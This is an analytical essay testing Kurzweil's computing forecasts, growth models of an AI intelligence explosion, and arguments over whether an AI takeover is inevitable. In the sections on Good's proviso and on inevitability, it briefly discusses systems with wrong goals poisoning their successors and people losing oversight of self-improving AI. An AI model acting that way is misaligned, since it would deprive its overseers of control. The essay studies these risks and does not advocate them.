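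The formula is also hard to reconcile with the equations behind it. In the formula, the growth rate rises by a factor of 20.4/6, or 3.4, each century. The model makes the growth rate proportional to N, so spending on computing must also have grown by a factor of only 3.4 per century, or 1.2% a year. The appendix gives that spending as about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which implies about $300 billion in 1905, when the industry consisted of tabulating machines and desk calculators. Actual spending grew far faster, while the growth of computing power sped up only a little. The most likely explanation is that improvements became harder to find, a possibility that growth models of AI research include but Kurzweil's equations leave out.

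### What $1,000 actually buys

Checking the forecast requires deciding what counts as one calculation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts operations on 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven decimal digits, so that old and new chips are comparable. AI systems mostly run on shorter numbers, which chips process much faster. The choice makes a large difference even for a single product. A reader of *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post defending Kurzweil's curve, worked through the figures for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card. The card does about 83 trillion general-purpose calculations per second, but its circuits for multiplying tables of 8-bit numbers do 661 trillion, or 1,321 trillion if the data contain enough zeros to skip.

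Kurzweil should get the more generous count, because his 2001 projections assumed that computers would mostly do the simple calculations of neural networks, at a hundredth of the usual cost or less. But even the highest figure for the RTX 4090 comes to 8 × 10^14 calculations per second for $1,000, about a thirteenth of what his formula gives for 2023.

The research group Epoch AI has the best recent data. It divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money buyers spent on them. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, a unit that counts an 8-bit calculation as eight operations. This equals about 1.75 × 10^14 8-bit calculations per second for $1,000. Kurzweil's formula gives 10^17 for that date, which is about 600 times too high. It predicted that hardware would reach the actual late-2025 level in 2017. Google's TPU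 v6e delivers two and a half times the average performance per dollar, but this figure is overstated because Epoch AI prices the chip at what Google pays its manufacturers. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would shrink the gap between the formula and the data by less than a factor of two.

His own later figures fall short of the formula too. In the 2024 interview, he gave the latest value on his chart as 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000. That is about an eightieth of the formula's value for 2023. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he reports that computing power per dollar has grown about 11,200-fold since 2005 and concludes that "we have kept on schedule". The formula, however, implies that it would grow about 220,000-fold by 2023.

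Kurzweil has also changed how he describes the shape of the trend, without drawing attention to it. In 2001 he stressed that his chart was not a straight line, but in 2024 he told Science Friday that it was "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". A straight line on such a graph represents ordinary exponential growth, which is what the equations produce without N.

Independent measurements show that growth in computing per dollar slowed after 2005. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) matched the prices of ordinary processors (CPUs) to their scores on standard tests. For graphics processors (GPUs), which run most AI, they used Epoch AI's data. The table shows their results and others, converted to the number of years it took for a dollar to buy twice as much computing.

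| Hardware | Period | Source | Years to double | Years to double on Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 2000–2005 | Coyle and Hampton | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| CPUs | 2005–2015 | Coyle and Hampton | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| CPUs | 2015–2022 | Coyle and Hampton | 21 | 1.0 |
| GPUs | 2006–2015 | Coyle and Hampton | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| GPUs | 2015–2022 | Coyle and Hampton | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Cheapest hardware | 2011–2017 | AI Impacts | 3 to 5 | 1.0 |
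| AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Best machine available | 2005–2023 | Kurzweil | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The 21-year figure is shaky because the cost of computing rose on one of the four tests. Without that test, the figure would be about eight years. Epoch AI's 1.7 years is also an average over an uneven period. Price-performance was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

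The forum post argues that figures like these cover a short period and so capture only one paradigm, which is bound to slow down before the next takes over. This is a fair point about the CPU figures, since Kurzweil's law is about successive paradigms and he follows the best machine of each year, whatever type of chip it uses. But Coyle and Hampton also combined CPUs and GPUs, weighted by their shares of the computing power of the world's top supercomputers, and the doubling time still lengthened, from about three years before 2015 to about five afterwards. Under the formula, each hundredfold gain should come sooner than the last, but one of the post's readers, a former chip designer, found that the best price-performance took six years to improve a hundredfold from 1997, nine years from 2003 and about eleven from 2012.

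Some older evidence does support acceleration. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites a 2011 calculation that the world's total computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. However, total capacity reflects the growing number of machines as well as the power of each, and the data end in 2007.

A longer doubling time postpones Kurzweil's later milestones by decades. In his 2024 book, he gives a doubling time of sixteen months for price-performance. If that rate continues, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, his estimate for the whole human race, in the mid-2070s instead of 2049. A lower estimate of the brain's computing power would bring the date forward. In his 2006 reply to Kelly, he gave a range of 10^14 to 10^16 for one brain, and $1,000 already buys the lower figure. In the 2024 interview he spoke of only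 about 10^12. Even at that figure, $1,000 would not buy the power of ten billion brains until the late 2050s.

Kurzweil's forecast for AI has held up better than his forecast for hardware. As of late 2026, human-level AI in 2029 no longer looks far-fetched, although chips are hundreds of times less cost-effective than his formula implied. Better algorithms and much larger budgets compensated for the shortfall.

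### Milestones, machines and other technologies

Kurzweil's evidence that change was accelerating before computers is a series of milestones. Cells took billions of years to appear, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and the World Wide Web only a few years. But people know recent history in more detail and tend to pick more events from it, so a list of milestones may show acceleration even if the pace of change was constant. Kurzweil answered this objection in his 2005 book by plotting fifteen lists, most of them by other people, and they showed the same pattern. The people who made those lists also lived in the present, so they may have shared the bias.

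Kurzweil accepts that the milestones cannot yield a date. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line on one of these charts, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" because the chart's time axis was logarithmic, and said the chart showed only that paradigm shifts had sped up. Extrapolating history has gone wrong before. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that in 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal output. Adams later expected progress to become a straight line to infinity by 2025.

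Kurzweil's choice of technologies raises a similar doubt. Besides computing, he plots memory, internet traffic and gene sequencing, and his 2024 book reports that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997%. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* argues that he cherry-picked such examples and left out technologies that don't follow the law. Airliners, for instance, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil answers that the law applies to all technology but can be measured precisely only in information technology, which leaves it untested everywhere else.

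Calculations per dollar leave out memory and electricity use. Epoch AI found that the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI hardware doubled only about every four years, roughly half as fast as its computing speed, so processors increasingly wait for data. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that Nvidia's B300 draws two to three times as much power as leading CPUs of 2025 and costs almost five times as much.

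Cheap computing has not sped up everything that uses it, either. Productivity growth has slowed in many countries since the mid-2000s, while computing kept getting cheaper. Coyle and Hampton conclude that computing power is not holding productivity back, and think businesses lack the skills and organisation to use it well.

### Whether a new paradigm must arrive

Every paradigm of computing so far has had a successor, but four transitions are too few to establish a law. Kurzweil partly concedes this in his reply to Kelly, where he wrote that anyone who extends an exponential trend must check that the paradigms to support it are available and will not run out. The forecast therefore depends on engineering evidence about particular technologies, not on the law alone.

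Kurzweil's forecast of the sixth paradigm was largely wrong about the technology. From around 2004 engineers could no longer shrink transistors without raising the power consumed per square millimetre of chip, and processors stopped getting much faster at single tasks. The industry turned to chips that do many calculations at once, above all GPUs. These are still integrated circuits made mostly of silicon, not the nanotube computers he had described. He can call parallel chips a new paradigm, since his definition covers any new approach to a problem, but with a definition that broad, anyone can always find a paradigm shift after the fact.

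Physics also limits computing. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and a commenter on the forum post estimates that reliable machines would need more than a hundred times that minimum. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could get around this minimum but would need extra steps and space. Kurzweil agrees that matter and energy impose an ultimate limit but does not expect computing to approach it this century. Even if he is right, we can't infer from the limit how quickly engineers will approach it.

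### Moore's law as a target

Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, described Moore's law as "a set of industry expectations and goals". On this view, the law came true partly because people believed it. From the 1990s, the chip industry published joint roadmaps that showed equipment makers what each generation of chips would need and when. A company that planned for slower progress could expect its rivals to overtake it.

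Kurzweil replied in 2001 that the trend is much older than the integrated circuit. The builders of relay and vacuum-tube machines had no Moore's law to aim at, yet their machines lie on the same curve. By his formula, about half of the century's growth, counted in powers of ten, came before 1965, when Moore first published his observation. This early growth shows that computing can improve exponentially without a shared target. The target may still have made a difference later, because the doubling time might have been longer if thousands of suppliers had not been working to the same timetable.

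### The comparison with biological evolution

The equations do not describe living things, because V measures computing power per unit of cost and N measures spending. The comparison with biology therefore rests on the milestones and on a general resemblance, since both processes build on their earlier results.

Natural selection also differs from engineering in that it keeps whatever happens to survive, while engineers can aim at a result they have never seen and can abandon a product that sells well. Evolution seems to accelerate mainly along the line that leads to humans. Bacteria, for example, have been evolving for billions of years without developing ever faster ways to evolve.

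Kurzweil argues that technology continues biological evolution, because evolution created humans and humans created technology. The history is correct, but one process can produce another that grows at a different rate, so any claim about how fast technology advances needs evidence about technology itself.

### The missing term for people

No symbol in Kurzweil's equations stands for a person or a decision, but his prose does give people a role. In 2004 he wrote that two resources sustain an evolutionary process: its own growing order and the "chaos" of its surroundings, from which it draws new options. He counted human ingenuity as part of this chaos, with the same role that mutations have in biology.

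The equations include human decisions only implicitly, in the constants. The constant c₂ depends on how much computing people use to design better computers and how much they use for films and games. The constants c₃ and c₄ depend on how much companies and governments choose to spend. According to Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose roughly sixteenfold, from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while the computing power that a dollar bought rose only 2.5 times. By the end of that period, the industry was buying about forty times as much computing power per quarter, mostly because executives had decided to spend more.

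Governments have also affected price-performance. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with American limits on exports to China. In Epoch AI's figures for 2024, the H20 delivers only about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100, which buyers elsewhere could get. Chinese companies still spent billions of dollars on the H20.

Kurzweil's best reply is that individual decisions cancel out. He wrote in 2001 that every point on his curves represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and found it remarkable that the curves were still so smooth. In a talk quoted in *Ray Kurzweil*, a page that collects his recent statements, he says that the trend "continues regardless of whether there is war or peace". In the 2005 appendix, he similarly says that the economy returned to its earlier path after the Great Depression as if nothing had happened.

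But people still wanted faster computers throughout those wars and depressions, and governments paid for some of the first electronic ones during the Second World War. The record shows that the trend can survive a disaster. It contains no case in which the major powers together tried to slow computing down, so we cannot tell from it whether they would succeed. Anyone who calls the outcome inevitable needs to know that. Kurzweil's model treats c₄ as a fixed positive number, which assumes that people will keep choosing to spend more. The model includes no evidence that they could not choose otherwise.

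## The argument that machines designing machines leads to an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from what a sufficiently intelligent machine could do. It doesn't rely on the price of computing, from which Kurzweil took his dates, and it gives no dates itself. Economists have recently turned the argument into equations that they can compare with data on AI research.

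### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He argued that such a machine would build better successors and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) calls this perhaps the best-known form of the idea and rejects it.

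Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor designs one 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than about 21% better than the original. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink so quickly, and Good gives no reason in this passage to expect them.

Good's proviso, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, concerns who is in charge after the growth and has no bearing on the growth itself. The proviso is demanding, because people would have to trust the machine before they could learn from it how to control it. It would also have to hold for each new generation. If every generation had a 99% chance of being docile, independently of the others, the chance that the first fifty were all docile would be only about 60%. The failures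 might not be independent. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that a system with the wrong goals could "poison" the development of its successors. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's argument as a series of premises. Chalmers used "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

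1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers made each premise conditional on the absence of obstacles such as a disaster or a decision to stop. He supported the second premise by arguing that people will probably build AI by a method they can improve, such as a learning algorithm, and that improving the method will give them AI+. The third premise needs the assumption missing from Good's passage, that a gain in intelligence always brings an equally large gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10% better than the last, the fiftieth is 117 times as good as the original.

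Chalmers supported this thesis mainly by arguing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. It also concerns a talent for design, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without having that talent. Both criticisms are sound. The thesis also does not say how long each generation would take. At two years per generation, the 117-fold improvement would take a century, which is too slow to be called an explosion.

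### The growth model

Economists have a standard model of research, published by Charles Jones in 1995, that replaces the proportionality thesis with quantities someone could measure. Applied to AI, it is

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R^λ

S is the level of software, meaning how much AI a given set of chips can train or run. R is research effort, and dS/dt is the rate at which software improves. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

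growth rate of S = R^λ / S^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. Doubling their number multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, which is less than two if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Every time software doubles, its growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β unless research effort rises. A fixed number of human researchers would therefore make slower and slower progress.

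Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R is proportional to S. With a constant c, the equation becomes

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates only if r = λ/β is greater than 1. In steady growth, r is the number of times software doubles each time research effort doubles. If r is 1, software grows at a constant exponential rate, as in the simplest version of Kurzweil's equations.

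If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or 93%, as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes about eleven months, and the infinite series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15 years. In theory, software becomes infinitely good within that time, but the acceleration is gentle for most of it. The first ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, take seven and a half years instead of ten at a constant pace.

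If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 2^0.15 times as long as the last, or 11% longer. The first ten doublings take almost seventeen years, and the eleventh takes nearly three. Software still improves without limit, but its growth rate keeps falling.

No real process could complete infinitely many doublings, even with r at 1.2. A chip performs a finite number of operations per second, so software cannot keep using it more efficiently forever. Chan and colleagues conclude that r must eventually drop below 1, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are. Training a leading AI model can take three months or more, but after twenty doublings the mathematical model implies a new doubling every three months. Developers can improve an AI model after its initial training, which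 avoids part of this delay, but it is unclear how far that can go.

Progress could still be very fast for a time if r were below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. The leading companies employ thousands. If research effort rose a thousandfold, then with λ = 0.6 the pace of progress would rise by a factor of 1000^0.6, or about 63, whatever the value of β. With β = 0.75 the pace would start falling at once, but software would have to become several million times better before the pace fell to a tenth of its peak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model, in which progress can also be rapid without amplifying itself, and can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees it speed up.

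The factor of 63 deserves little trust. Economists have tested these equations only on growth of a few percent a year, and a thousand times as many researchers would still have to share the same chips for their experiments. But the example shows that how large the initial jump would be is a separate question from whether progress would then keep accelerating.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

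Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that their intelligence would then grow faster and faster until it exceeded ours by several orders of magnitude. In a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), for example, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an extreme claim needs exceptionally strong evidence, and finds that its defenders have not supplied it.

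Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because chip companies kept increasing their research while its productivity fell eighteenfold. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

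The growth model already includes this difficulty as β, and an explosion is still possible if λ is larger than β. Thorstad's example of computer chips points that way. Research increased eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the same 43 years. Each doubling of research therefore came with about five doublings of transistors, so r for chips was about 5. That figure overstates what extra researchers alone could have achieved, since the chip companies were also buying more equipment. Ideas were getting harder to find, but not fast enough to prevent acceleration if the chips had been doing the research.

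Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, for the reason given by Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work cannot speed up, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. This is a good argument against infinite growth, but a company that worked ten times as fast would still do a decade's work in a year. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances fast enough. Whether automation will advance that fast depends on which tasks turn out to be hard to automate, and Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on that.

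The physical limits Thorstad describes mostly concern hardware. Transistors are already only about ten atoms wide, factories cost billions of dollars, and chips overheat. These limits would not stop an explosion driven by software alone, because it would use existing chips. But if software improvements reached a limit, better hardware could not keep the explosion going at the same speed, because new chips and factories take years to develop and build.

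Another objection is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power. The best chip of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as the best of 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. However, whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. The growth model avoids this issue when software improves by needing less computing power, because running twice as many copies of a competent researcher does not require the copies to be more intelligent. When software improves by becoming more capable, the model needs an assumption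 about how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth, and Chan and colleagues admit that theirs is questionable.

Thorstad is most convincing about how long the growth would have to last. In 1960, a well-known model of population growth that fitted the existing data implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over eight billion. Growth can accelerate for decades and then slow, so evidence that AI research is speeding up now cannot show that the acceleration will continue through twenty or thirty doublings.

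This shows that Good's "unquestionably" was unjustified and leaves Chalmers's third premise without support. It is a much weaker objection to the more modest claim that most researchers now discuss. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of progress into months or less. That would require perhaps ten doublings, not an intelligence as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's. The economist Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares the terms writers have coined since Good and finds that others did not adopt most of them. People who disagree about whether an explosion is coming may therefore be predicting quite different things.

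### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used the history of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and two of the three include values below 1. Across the subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01.

The table compares these averages with the two examples above. It assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues' figure for recent progress in training efficiency. It leaves out any initial jump in the number of researchers.

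| λ and β | r | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings | Improvement in software before progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% of the last | 2.8 years | 10 billion times |
| 0.6 and 0.75 | 0.8 | 111% of the last | 6.3 years | never |
| 1.40 and 1.01 (Chan and colleagues) | 1.4 | 76% of the last | 1.5 years | about 370 times |

The values of r in the top and bottom rows are close, but the outcomes are very different. The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth accelerates, while the difference between them determines how sharply. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, software would have to become ten billion times better before progress was ten times as fast as today, and it might well reach its physical limits first. An estimate of r above 1 is therefore not enough to predict a dramatic explosion.

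The average λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas Chan and colleagues themselves expect extra researchers to duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers roughly, by counting people who had published papers in a field. Their data also come from a period when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the progress they credit to research may have come from bigger computers. An explosion on a fixed stock of chips would lack that growth in computing power, and r would be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

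Even supporters of the idea put little weight on exact figures. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that if AI fully automates its own research, there is about a 60% chance that software improvements alone will produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they will produce more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

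### Computing power, data and human tasks

The growth model assumes that AI researchers can be productive without more chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this by estimating how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for computing power. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a company with many more researchers could make do with the chips it has. In an alternative model, where useful experiments get bigger as the leading AI models do, they found almost no substitution, which would mean that a million extra researchers with no extra chips would achieve almost nothing.

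The two models thus give opposite answers from the same history. They differ on whether small experiments can show what will work at full scale. Researchers already extrapolate from small models to large ones, and AI might help them do it better. But some inventions show their value only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with plenty of computing power and fairly small ones with little. Companies also behave as if experiments mattered a great deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

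Cunningham and colleagues add another possibility, which they call a growth spurt: AI research might speed up sharply for a while and then stall on whatever AI could not improve. Suppose that training a model has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage needed no computing power at all, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare today's agents to robots that help people pick apples and mostly reach the low-hanging ones, because so far the agents have mostly found the easier improvements.

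Tasks that only people can do may also hold research back. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity eventually grows at the slower of two rates. The first is the rate at which better software adds to effective computing power, and the second depends on how fast the share of human-only tasks shrinks. So the AI workforce could double every month without causing an explosion if people still had to do nearly the same share of the tasks.

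Other feedback loops work in the opposite direction. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. When Davidson and colleagues include such loops in a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The infinity comes from the equations, since nothing in an economy can become infinite. But the result suggests that the acceleration could continue even if software progress reached a limit, although loops that depend on building factories and power stations are much slower than those that depend only on code.

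### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to calculate whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They followed one round of the loop and checked whether the effect at the end was larger than the one at the start. This method doesn't require knowing exactly how AI and people combine in research.

They count both people and computing power as research effort. In recent years this effort has roughly tripled annually, and so has the efficiency of algorithms, so they assume that doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. Doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort again, which means about 15% more effort for every point.

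The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which comes to 9% per point over those 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If productivity only doubled, the gain is about 4% per point.

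This is the most direct evidence that no explosion is under way, but it has a serious weakness because it averages over more than a year in which the effect was probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest models could be above 15% while the average stays below it, and companies have not published the figures that would show whether they are. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed cannot settle the matter either, because a one-time gain from better tools would look the same for now.

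METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) is a July note by Whitfill and Cunningham about a paper they wrote with seven other economists. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They consider why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, chips and experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming. They "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". Chan and colleagues, citing the same research, go further and think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

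### The forecasts of November 2026

Forecasters who have seen much the same evidence still disagree. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

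AI's progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Patel quotes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and care little about theory. If so, a system that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas and keeps the ones that work could make rapid progress without asking powerful questions.

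The reply depends on having a reliable way to tell what works. Cindy Wu objected that defining a good measure of general intelligence is most of the problem. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, names several candidates, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that inventions in AI tend to be general. The transformer was designed for translation but also proved good at generating text and images.

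Patel is right that AI research has better measures than most sciences. But when Kirgis and colleagues had agents write papers on questions without a fixed score, the papers were poor, which is a reason for caution. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow skills that are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, than in everything at once. Patel would answer that narrow skill at AI research is enough for the loop, because that research would then produce more general systems.

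Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Patel about the feedback loop. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil says the evidence does not justify much confidence in a "software-only singularity", in which AI uses a fixed pool of chips and data so much more efficiently that progress accelerates through many orders of magnitude. He puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10–20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

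In terms of the growth model, Erdil doubts that r stays above 1 for long enough when chips and data are fixed. Nobody has observed AI research under those conditions, because chips and data have grown too, so we cannot tell from the historical record whether he or Kokotajlo is right. Both said the difference between their probabilities matters less than it seems, since even the lower one is high enough to require a serious plan.

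### Which premises have support

Good's claim that machines can help to design better machines is now well supported, and it is hardly disputed for tasks with a fixed goal and a clear score. His definition, however, requires a machine that surpasses people at every part of the work. Anthropic writes "We are not there yet" about AI that designs its own successor without human help. But the speed of recent progress makes Chalmers's first two premises much more plausible than they were in 2010.

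The proportionality thesis is false if "always" means forever. Whether it holds for the next ten doublings or so is an open question. The central estimates of r support it, but they come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so they don't show what would happen without that growth. Confidence either way rests on a guess about how far small experiments can replace large ones.

AI companies could reduce that uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models. They also suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

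None of these measurements would test Good's proviso, because the growth equations contain no term for docility. A value of r above 1 would make the proviso more urgent but no more likely to hold. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, and that reliably using AI to oversee other AI is still unsolved.

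## Whether the takeover is inevitable

The growth equations describe how fast AI could improve if machines did all the research, but they do not show that companies must hand the research over. Anyone who calls the takeover inevitable must therefore also argue that people could not stop it. Claims of inevitability belong to an old debate about technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it.

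### What determinists claim

The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, argued that technology advances along a single path, in which the steam mill had to come after the hand mill, and nuclear power after electricity. He pointed out that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that technology rarely leaps ahead; nobody in 1700, for instance, tried to extract power from the atom. He gave two reasons for this order: people can build only what they know how to build, and they need industries able to make the parts. James Watt, for example, understood steam, but he and his partner struggled to fit a piston to its cylinder.

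Heilbroner's sequence applies only to societies that want to develop technology, and he granted that rewards and policy influence where technology advances. Interchangeable parts, for example, failed to catch on in France and England but did in America, largely because the government supported them. A fixed order of steps does not force anyone to take the next one. Even if programming must be automated before AI research can be, people might still be able to stop after automating programming.

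The steps can also take different forms. *technological inevitability* (2008) uses histories of railways, Chicago's grain market and electric power to argue that other machines and institutions would have worked about as well. *No True Scotland* collects cases of premodern societies whose technologies diverged, and treats them as a sign that more paths are viable than people assume. The premodern cases are weaker evidence about modern economies, because a society with few rivals can keep an unusual technology without anyone overtaking it.

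The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that once people know the most efficient method, they adopt it, and their other values stop counting. He called efficient methods of every kind "technique", whether used in offices, propaganda or factories. The political theorist Langdon Winner traced similar ideas through two centuries of writing in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). In the theories he examined, technology "governs its own course, speed, and destination", which is close to what Kurzweil predicted in 2004. Those theories described a world in which people still designed the machines, so if they were right, people can lose control of technology long before machines take over its design.

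In 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber separated three claims that writers had been calling technological determinism. The first is that technology develops according to laws, so only one future is possible whatever people want. The second is that people have come to judge everything by efficiency and no longer ask whether an efficient method is good. The third is that technology has unintended consequences, so even careful people do not control the outcome. Bimber thought only the first should be called technological determinism.

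Kurzweil can call the takeover inevitable only if a law of technological development makes human decisions irrelevant. If companies automate AI design because they prize efficiency, they could change their minds or a government could overrule them. If people lose control by accident, for instance because AI reviewers deliver verdicts faster than anyone can read them, more foresight might prevent it. Kurzweil does speak of a law, but in 2001 he wrote that the main force driving technology is "economic imperative" and that his forecasts do not rest on destiny. He explains the trend by what people want and how they compete, so his evidence fits the efficiency explanation.

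### Kurzweil's case against broad restraint

Kurzweil made his case in 2000 and 2001. It has five steps:

1. Each advance towards more intelligent machines pays whoever makes it.
2. Whoever refuses loses to competitors, so giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies, and nations".
3. Technologies depend on one another so closely that people cannot drop the dangerous ones and keep the rest.
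4. A ban on a broad field drives the work underground, where the least responsible people carry it on.
5. Therefore, broad restraint fails.

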